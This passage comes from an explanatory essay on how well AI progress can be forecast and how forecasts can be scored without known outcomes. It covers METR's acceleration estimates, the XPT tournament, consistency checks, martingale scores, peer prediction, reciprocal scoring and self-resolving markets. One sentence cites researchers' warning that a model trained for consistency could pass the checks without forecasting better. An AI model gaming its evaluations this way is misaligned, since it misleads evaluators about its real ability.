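After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by less than a month, which is shorter than the usual gap between record-breaking models. After a hundredfold gain, they differ by 15 months. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record for most of a year and still have the wrong model of what happens next. The trend in the first row cannot continue forever, since it would imply infinitely many doublings within 40 months.

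Some evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's own version of the ECI. For capabilities more broadly, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about twofold, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. That interval is wide for forecasting dates, since a gain that would have taken 47 months at the old pace would take about 36 months at the lower end and less than 16 at the upper.

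Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress, which comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes half and only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two thirds. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about that speed-up, Cotra estimates that labour must increase by a factor of four to nine, or perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

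Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, and thinks the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but that the shortage could still start to matter later.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check much of it. Waiting will show how fast public models improve, but may not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

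### Scores on a single benchmark

Forecasts about a particular benchmark can become hard to check when models become too capable for it to measure. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest software time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra expected the true figure to pass 100 hours by December.

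A calibrated forecaster should see one in five results land above the 80th percentile, so such a result would not by itself show that the forecast was bad. Measuring the result is a larger problem. METR's original tasks included only 19 that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough harder tasks of the same kind to measure the best models through the end of the year.

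*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Forecasting models' time horizon on the old tasks is therefore a different question from forecasting it on the new mix.

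Luck in training also affects scores on single benchmarks. Developers usually train only one large model of a given design, so nobody sees how differently it might have turned out. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's initial settings and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

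At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer numbers and models that had not. As the models got bigger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of successful runs, meaning those with more than 20 percent accuracy, mostly rose gradually. Somebody who trained one model of each size might therefore have seen a sudden breakthrough, a smooth improvement or neither, depending on the random seeds.

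Repeating the full training of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset parts of its final layers at random and continued its training, 80 times for each mixture of training data. When 5 percent of the data came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they could not answer in the right format. At 10 percent, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25 percent, the score from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 performed at about the level of guessing or better. The clusters also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so they did not come from pass-or-fail marking.

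These models are much smaller than the best ones, and resetting a few layers is not the same as training from scratch. Still, the experiment gives a direct estimate of noise that a record of released models cannot provide. Suppose 40 percent of runs at some size would learn a skill. The best possible forecast for a single run is 40 percent, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Whether any model will learn the skill is easier to predict. If five developers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. The date of the first success anywhere may therefore be more predictable than the abilities of any particular model.

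### Dates of one-off achievements

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on subjects relevant to existential risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some for the next few years and some for 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172.

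Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
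| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. If we treat them as one event and use the typical ratio between the two groups' probabilities, the experts' advantage is only about three to one. Four surprises with a common cause are also much weaker evidence about calibration than four independent ones would be.

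Expecting rapid change made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

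Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Extending the trend is therefore a natural baseline for forecasts of AI progress.

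An achievement also needs a definition, and small differences in wording can move its date by years. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". The XPT avoided this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by 2030. The question will therefore have a clear answer, though it will depend partly on Bostrom's judgment. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he would affirm it, and domain experts gave 9 percent.

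A precise threshold can be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test. In a February 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, experts and the public predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many respondents doubted this would mean much, and that one noted some system would eventually pass by chance given enough attempts. If 20 systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing through luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. By July, several AI systems had results close to the superforecasters'. If a system passes early, that would favour the superforecasters' date, but not necessarily any view about how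 good AI is at forecasting.

Scenarios are harder still to score. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes in detail how AI might automate AI research within a few years. In November 2026, two writers compared it with events and reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 percent reliability inside AI companies, and found that the scenario's figures were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. With a doubling time of four months, closing that gap would take about 27 months.

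The two conclusions are compatible, because one is about the pace of improvement on benchmarks and the other is about messy, real research tasks. Naam found a similar problem with extrapolations of METR's trend, which exceeded the companies' figures by factors of 33 and 41. Neither comparison is a score, because a scenario describes one path without giving a probability for each event along it. Its critics and defenders can therefore choose which parts to check after they know what happened. To test it properly, someone would have to list its dated predictions in advance, attach probabilities to them and compare the result with a simple trend.

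### From a few years to a few decades

Very few forecasts made decades ago came with probabilities, so there is little direct evidence about long-range accuracy. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock wrote that he saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and a few lucky hits. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

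A more encouraging 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Sempere reports that experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07.

That score is weak evidence of skill, because somebody who knew only that 7.6 percent of such events happen would also get 0.07 by giving that probability every time. The comparison between specialists and generalists on the same questions is better evidence. It shows that some knowledge remains useful for decades when the subject changes slowly. AI progress, however, may be a subject that changes quickly.

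With so few long-range records, people often trust forecasters about the distant future because they did well on short-range questions. Sempere gives several reasons to doubt this inference:

- Forecasters improve by predicting, checking the result and correcting themselves. They can't do this many times with questions that take 20 years to resolve.
- Short-range questions teach forecasters that things change more slowly than people think. This habit may be wrong over longer periods, and forecasters may not know which of their intuitions depend on it.
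- Predicting no change gives forecasters a good record until a rare catastrophe happens.
- Groups with good short-range records disagree with each other. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected AI to bring much more change than the XPT's superforecasters did.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because if both groups have good short-range records, we can't use those records to decide which group to believe. The other objections are reasons short-range skill might not carry over, but they don't prove that it doesn't. Someone who has learned to look up base rates, consider several explanations and admit uncertainty may benefit from these habits over any period. Sempere also concludes that forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways of trying to understand where AI is heading.

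The XPT provides a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so participants' accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates of risk.

But the test could easily have missed a real relationship, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. In the Good Judgment Project, which had around 130 questions per season, forecasters' rankings from one season to the next had a correlation of about 0.4. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that correlation would be about 0.16 with 38 questions. If skill and risk estimates truly had a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between measured accuracy and risk estimates would be only about 0.12, below the roughly 0.15 needed for significance with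 169 participants. A correlation also can detect only a difference in average opinion. If skilled forecasters were clustered around the true risk and unskilled ones were scattered evenly on both sides of it, the correlation would be zero even though the skilled forecasters' estimates were more accurate.

The test does not show whether people who are accurate over two years are also accurate over ten or twenty. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a comparison between accuracy at about three years and at about eight. That will be better evidence than any available now, though 2030 is still far short of 2100.

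### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict that growth. If we could work out today what we will discover only tomorrow, he reasoned, we would already have discovered it.

The argument is convincing for the content of a discovery, but a forecaster can often predict a rate or a date without knowing the content. Epoch AI did not know how Anthropic would build Fable 5.2, yet the top of its forecast range for early November almost exactly matched the model's score. An insurer can likewise estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper himself accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as what will happen under stated economic conditions.

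This reply works only as long as new discoveries have about the same combined effect as past ones. The discovery of reasoning models changed the rate of progress, and within two years the old trend line was off by 19 points as a result. A forecaster can allow for such breaks by looking at how often they have happened before, but the ECI's history is too short to show more than one or two. AI systems that contribute to research could cause another break.

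The content of a forecast matters most when it concerns effects on society. A score on a capability index does not determine whether AI systems will be cheap, who will control them or what laws people will pass in response. Sempere suspects that forecasters may not be considering the possibility that turns out to be true, and notes that most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A forecaster who has left out the right possibility cannot reach it by adjusting the probabilities of the others. The forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else" and eventually learn from outcomes whether that share was too small, but can't learn in advance what the something else will be.

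## What can be used when no outcome will arrive in time?

A forecast for 2100 may influence decisions now, decades before anyone can score it. Until then, a tester can compare it only with other forecasts: the same forecaster's answers to related questions, the forecaster's later answers to the same question, or other people's answers.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, it must have a 40 percent chance of not happening. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning a presidential election, and is willing to bet at those odds. A bettor can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, a profit of at least 20 cents whoever wins.

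Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a simulated market. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are a and b, this profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure is zero if the two forecasts, a and b, add up to 100 percent. Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent give 0.01, while forecasts of 89 and 1 percent give 0.057, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100 percent. Errors near 0 or 100 percent count for more because the odds there are more extreme.

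The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models of the time, and compared the results with Brier scores on 242 resolved questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 written from news articles. The table gives some of the correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score. A high correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The third column is worked out from the rules.

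| Check | Rule | Does always saying 50% pass? | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Either event | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A)P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

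With a second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. If inconsistency and Brier score both followed bell curves, correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 would mean that the more consistent of two forecasters was also the more accurate 66 to 82 percent of the time. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link may exist because better models are better at everything. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, correlated less strongly with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38).

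A forecaster who always says 50 percent passes the negation check because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The paper mentions three checks that this forecaster would pass, but under its rules the forecaster passes seven. The forecaster fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. A plausible reason is that models can score better on the other seven by staying close to 50 percent.

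Even all ten checks together cannot detect forecasts that are wrong but consistent with each other. Someone could list every possible combination of events, give each one an arbitrary probability, and calculate all other forecasts from these. The forecasts would never contradict each other, but they might be unrelated to what actually happens.

Correcting an inconsistency guarantees some improvement. If the forecaster in the election example changes both forecasts from 60 to 50 percent, the sum of the two Brier scores falls from 0.52 to 0.50 whichever party wins. But the score on the winner's question gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.25, so improvement isn't guaranteed on any particular question. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or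 become more accurate. They warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

### Predictable changes of mind

Another check compares a forecaster's present forecast with later ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60 percent chance of becoming law. A committee votes on it tomorrow, and the forecaster plans to say 80 percent if the committee approves the bill and 30 percent if it does not. These forecasts are consistent only if the forecaster thinks the committee has a 60 percent chance of approving the bill, because 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If the forecaster thinks approval is 80 percent likely, the average of tomorrow's forecasts is 70 percent, so today's forecast should be 70 percent too.

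In general, a rational forecaster expects the next forecast to equal the present one on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. New evidence can move the forecast a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the forecast itself. Calibration is the same requirement with the outcome in place of the next forecast.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting a straight line:

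change in forecast = M × first forecast + constant + error.

If M is positive, high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, as if the forecaster were collecting arguments for an existing opinion. With an M of 0.04, the average change in a forecast of 80 percent is 2.4 percentage points higher than the average change in a forecast of 20 percent.

The researchers tested six language models on forecasting questions, controversial opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability expressed in each step of a model's reasoning. When models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. Its average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, M was never statistically distinguishable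 from zero.

On the forecasting questions, combinations with a larger absolute value of M had worse Brier scores. An M of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, the score from always saying 50 percent, and an M of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. These were weak forecasters, so the result may not apply to good ones. The paper describes the correlation as positive in every setting, but acknowledges in its limitations that the study did not show one for paper review. According to He and colleagues, acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as correct answers.

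A predictable change shows that something is wrong, but not which forecast is at fault. If a model starts out too cautious, giving 65 percent to events that happen 80 percent of the time, a predictable rise to 80 is an improvement. Errors in measuring the forecasts also affect M. When GPT-4o reads a first forecast as higher than it was, its next reading will usually be lower, which looks like a downward revision. If independent reading errors make up 10 percent of the variance in first forecasts, M will be about −0.1 even for a perfectly rational forecaster. The true entrenchment may therefore be larger than the study found.

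This test is even easier to pass without knowledge than the consistency checks are. A forecaster who looks up a base rate for each question and never changes it has an M of exactly zero.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

A tester can also score forecasts against other people's reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction, which treats each person's report as a forecast of what somebody else will report.

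Suppose two engineers assess a design for a nuclear waste store that must stay sealed for 10,000 years. Half of such designs are sound, and each engineer independently judges correctly 80 percent of the time. An engineer who thinks the design is sound should give a 68 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that the other will call it sound, and one who thinks it is unsound should give 32 percent. The tester asks each engineer only for a verdict, converts it into the matching forecast, and uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with the other engineer's verdict.

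If the other engineer is honest, an engineer who thinks the design is sound expects a score of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for lying. Lower scores are better, so honesty is the better choice. But if both agree to call every design sound, they each score 0.10 without inspecting anything.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods for eliciting beliefs when the answers can't be checked against the truth. It describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than workers who received a fixed payment. Coordination was unusually easy because people played many rounds and could see the possible payments. The experiment also favoured fixed pay, because telling the truth took no effort.

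Peer prediction also requires the tester to know how common sound designs are and how reliable the engineers are. The tester doesn't need to know this with the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. The tester asks everyone for their own answer and for the share of people who will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If many engineers assess a sound design, 80 percent will call it sound. Those engineers will predict that 68 percent of people call it sound, and the others will predict 32 percent, so the average prediction will be 61 percent. "Sound" is therefore more common than predicted, and engineers who think the design is sound can expect this.

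A related method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, and it can find a correct answer that most people reject. Suppose 60 percent of a group believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 80 percent of the group to agree. The other 40 percent know that it isn't, but expect 70 percent to make the mistake. The average prediction is that 76 percent will say yes. Only 60 percent do, so "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct. MIT News reports that choosing answers this way reduced errors by 21.3 percent compared with majority voting, on subjects such as state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices. The method depends on a minority who know the truth and also know that others don't, and there may be no such minority for a question about 2100.

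The evidence for the truth serum is thin, because most experiments didn't explain it to participants. They only told people that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It often works. In one experiment, people donated 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real, while others said they would donate 77 percent when it was hypothetical. Among people who were told that honesty paid, the hypothetical figure was 47 percent. Even if the method makes forecasters honest, though, they may still know nothing about the future.

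### Two teams with no answer key

Reciprocal scoring is designed specifically for forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to do careful research and reach good answers, their best strategy is to do the same. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for existential risks. Forecasters get their scores straight away, even when the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100.

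The 2021 paper gives an example of how reciprocal scoring can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could agree on 500 million after serious work, on 100 million after a quick web search, or on zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that one of them always works hard, and that careful researchers will reach the same number, only the careful answer remains stable. But it is doubtful that careful researchers will agree on the questions that need this method.

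Forecasters may also ignore information that they don't expect the other team to have. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. This estimate is too optimistic if nobody on the team reads the article's language, because the chances are then not independent.

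To test the method, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. They told one group that accuracy would determine the prizes, a second that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random. They measured each person's squared error relative to the third group's, so lower is better. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 for those in the random draw. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did significantly better than the third.

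On a second measure, which used five percentiles from each forecast, people rewarded for accuracy did significantly better than those predicting the superforecasters' forecasts. However, this measure is not proper. It adds up the squared distances between the percentiles and the outcome, so forecasters could improve their expected score by hiding their uncertainty and giving the same number for all five.

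The more serious limitation is that the experiment was not really reciprocal, because the superforecasters were trying to predict the actual outcomes. They had also been selected for their past accuracy, so, as Lehmann points out, the participants could reasonably treat their forecasts as a close substitute for the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when two teams predict only each other. Karger and colleagues tried that with two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters, who estimated how 13 government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but there was no outcome to compare them with.

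Two teams may agree because they have made the same mistake. Suppose the correct answer is 100, but everyone relies on a source that is 40 too high, and each person's own error adds or subtracts about 10. The other team's median will be near 140. A typical forecaster will be about 10 away from it, while someone who notices the faulty source and answers 100 will be 40 away. Under squared error, reciprocal scoring will penalise that person about 16 times as much as the typical forecaster. Adding more teams that use the same source would not fix this.

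### Markets that close themselves

Ordinary prediction markets pay traders when the question resolves. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one that pays according to its own final forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the last one before closing is r, you receive

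r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose you raise the forecast from 50 to 70 percent. You gain 0.17 if the market closes at 80 percent and lose 0.26 if it closes at 30 percent.

The last forecaster is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because that person has seen everyone else's forecast and has information of their own. Earlier forecasters might be tempted to mislead that person. To prevent this, the market pays a flat fee to the last few forecasters and scores only the earlier ones, whose influence has had time to fade as new information arrived. Nobody knows in advance who will be last. If everyone just repeats the first forecast, q equals p every time and the payment is zero, whereas this kind of lazy agreement pays well in peer prediction.

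Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and have information that is independent once we know the true answer. The last assumption fails if the forecasters have all read the same misleading report. Each new forecaster then treats the earlier forecasts as separate confirmations, so the market's probability for the wrong answer rises, and the market pays the forecasters who raised it. There are also dishonest equilibria, including one in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no". The paper leaves experiments to future work.

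### The crowd as the answer key

A simpler option is to treat the crowd's forecast as the correct answer. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, partly do this in a dataset of 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. They judge a language model's answers by the outcomes, but judge its confidence against a target based on the crowd's last forecast before the question resolved. For a yes-or-no question, let P be the probability that the crowd gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. The target is

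C = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(P/0.5).

The confidence score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and a target, C. The target is 50 percent if the crowd was undecided, 70 percent if it gave the correct answer 90 percent, and only 73 percent if it was completely certain and right. A model that matched the crowd's 90 percent would therefore be marked as overconfident. The formula also uses the outcome, so the score can't be computed until the outcome is known.

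A simpler answer key would be the crowd's forecast c, with a forecast f scored by (f − c)². This score is available before the outcome is known and doesn't depend on the luck of single outcomes. The market prices that Levy used as training targets have the same advantages. But a forecaster gets the best possible score by repeating c, even when c is wrong. If the crowd says 60 percent for a set of events that happen 80 percent of the time, a forecast of 60 percent scores better than a forecast of 80 percent.

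| Forecast | Score against the crowd | Expected Brier score against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, copying the crowd | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80%, correct | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The better forecaster gets the worse score against the crowd, and adding more questions will not correct this. The error is especially damaging when testing AI systems that may already forecast better than most people. Scoring against a later crowd forecast is less restrictive. If the crowd moves from 30 to 90 percent as news arrives, someone who said 80 percent at the start gets credit for being ahead of it, but still gets no credit for knowing something the crowd never learns.

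### Why these methods still depend on outcomes

The reason to trust these methods is that they have agreed with known answers elsewhere. Consistency correlated with accuracy on questions that resolved within a few months, reciprocal scoring was tested over less than four weeks, and the surprisingly popular method was tested on facts that someone could look up. Using these methods for the distant future assumes that they would agree with the answers there too.

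Choice-matching, one method Lehmann describes, adds a question whose outcome will be known sooner. A tester might ask what share of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and also whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. Forecasters earn points for their own accuracy on the 2030 question and for the accuracy on it of others who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion sceptic then has a reason to answer honestly about 2100, to share the scores of other sceptics. But the 2030 outcome tests only the short-range forecasts. Sceptics can earn points for being right about the milestone even if fusion becomes the main source of energy by 2100.

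Agreement is also likely to be less reliable over long periods, because forecasters get few chances to correct themselves. A shared mistake about 2100 may go uncorrected for decades, and during that time every method that rewards agreement will favour the people who make it. Consistency checks don't reward agreement, but they would not detect the mistake either.

Testers can measure part of this problem by checking whether each method's results correlate less with accuracy as the lead time grows from a month to a year to several years. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone who records models' forecasts on these questions now can later find out whether the more consistent models were also more accurate several years ahead.
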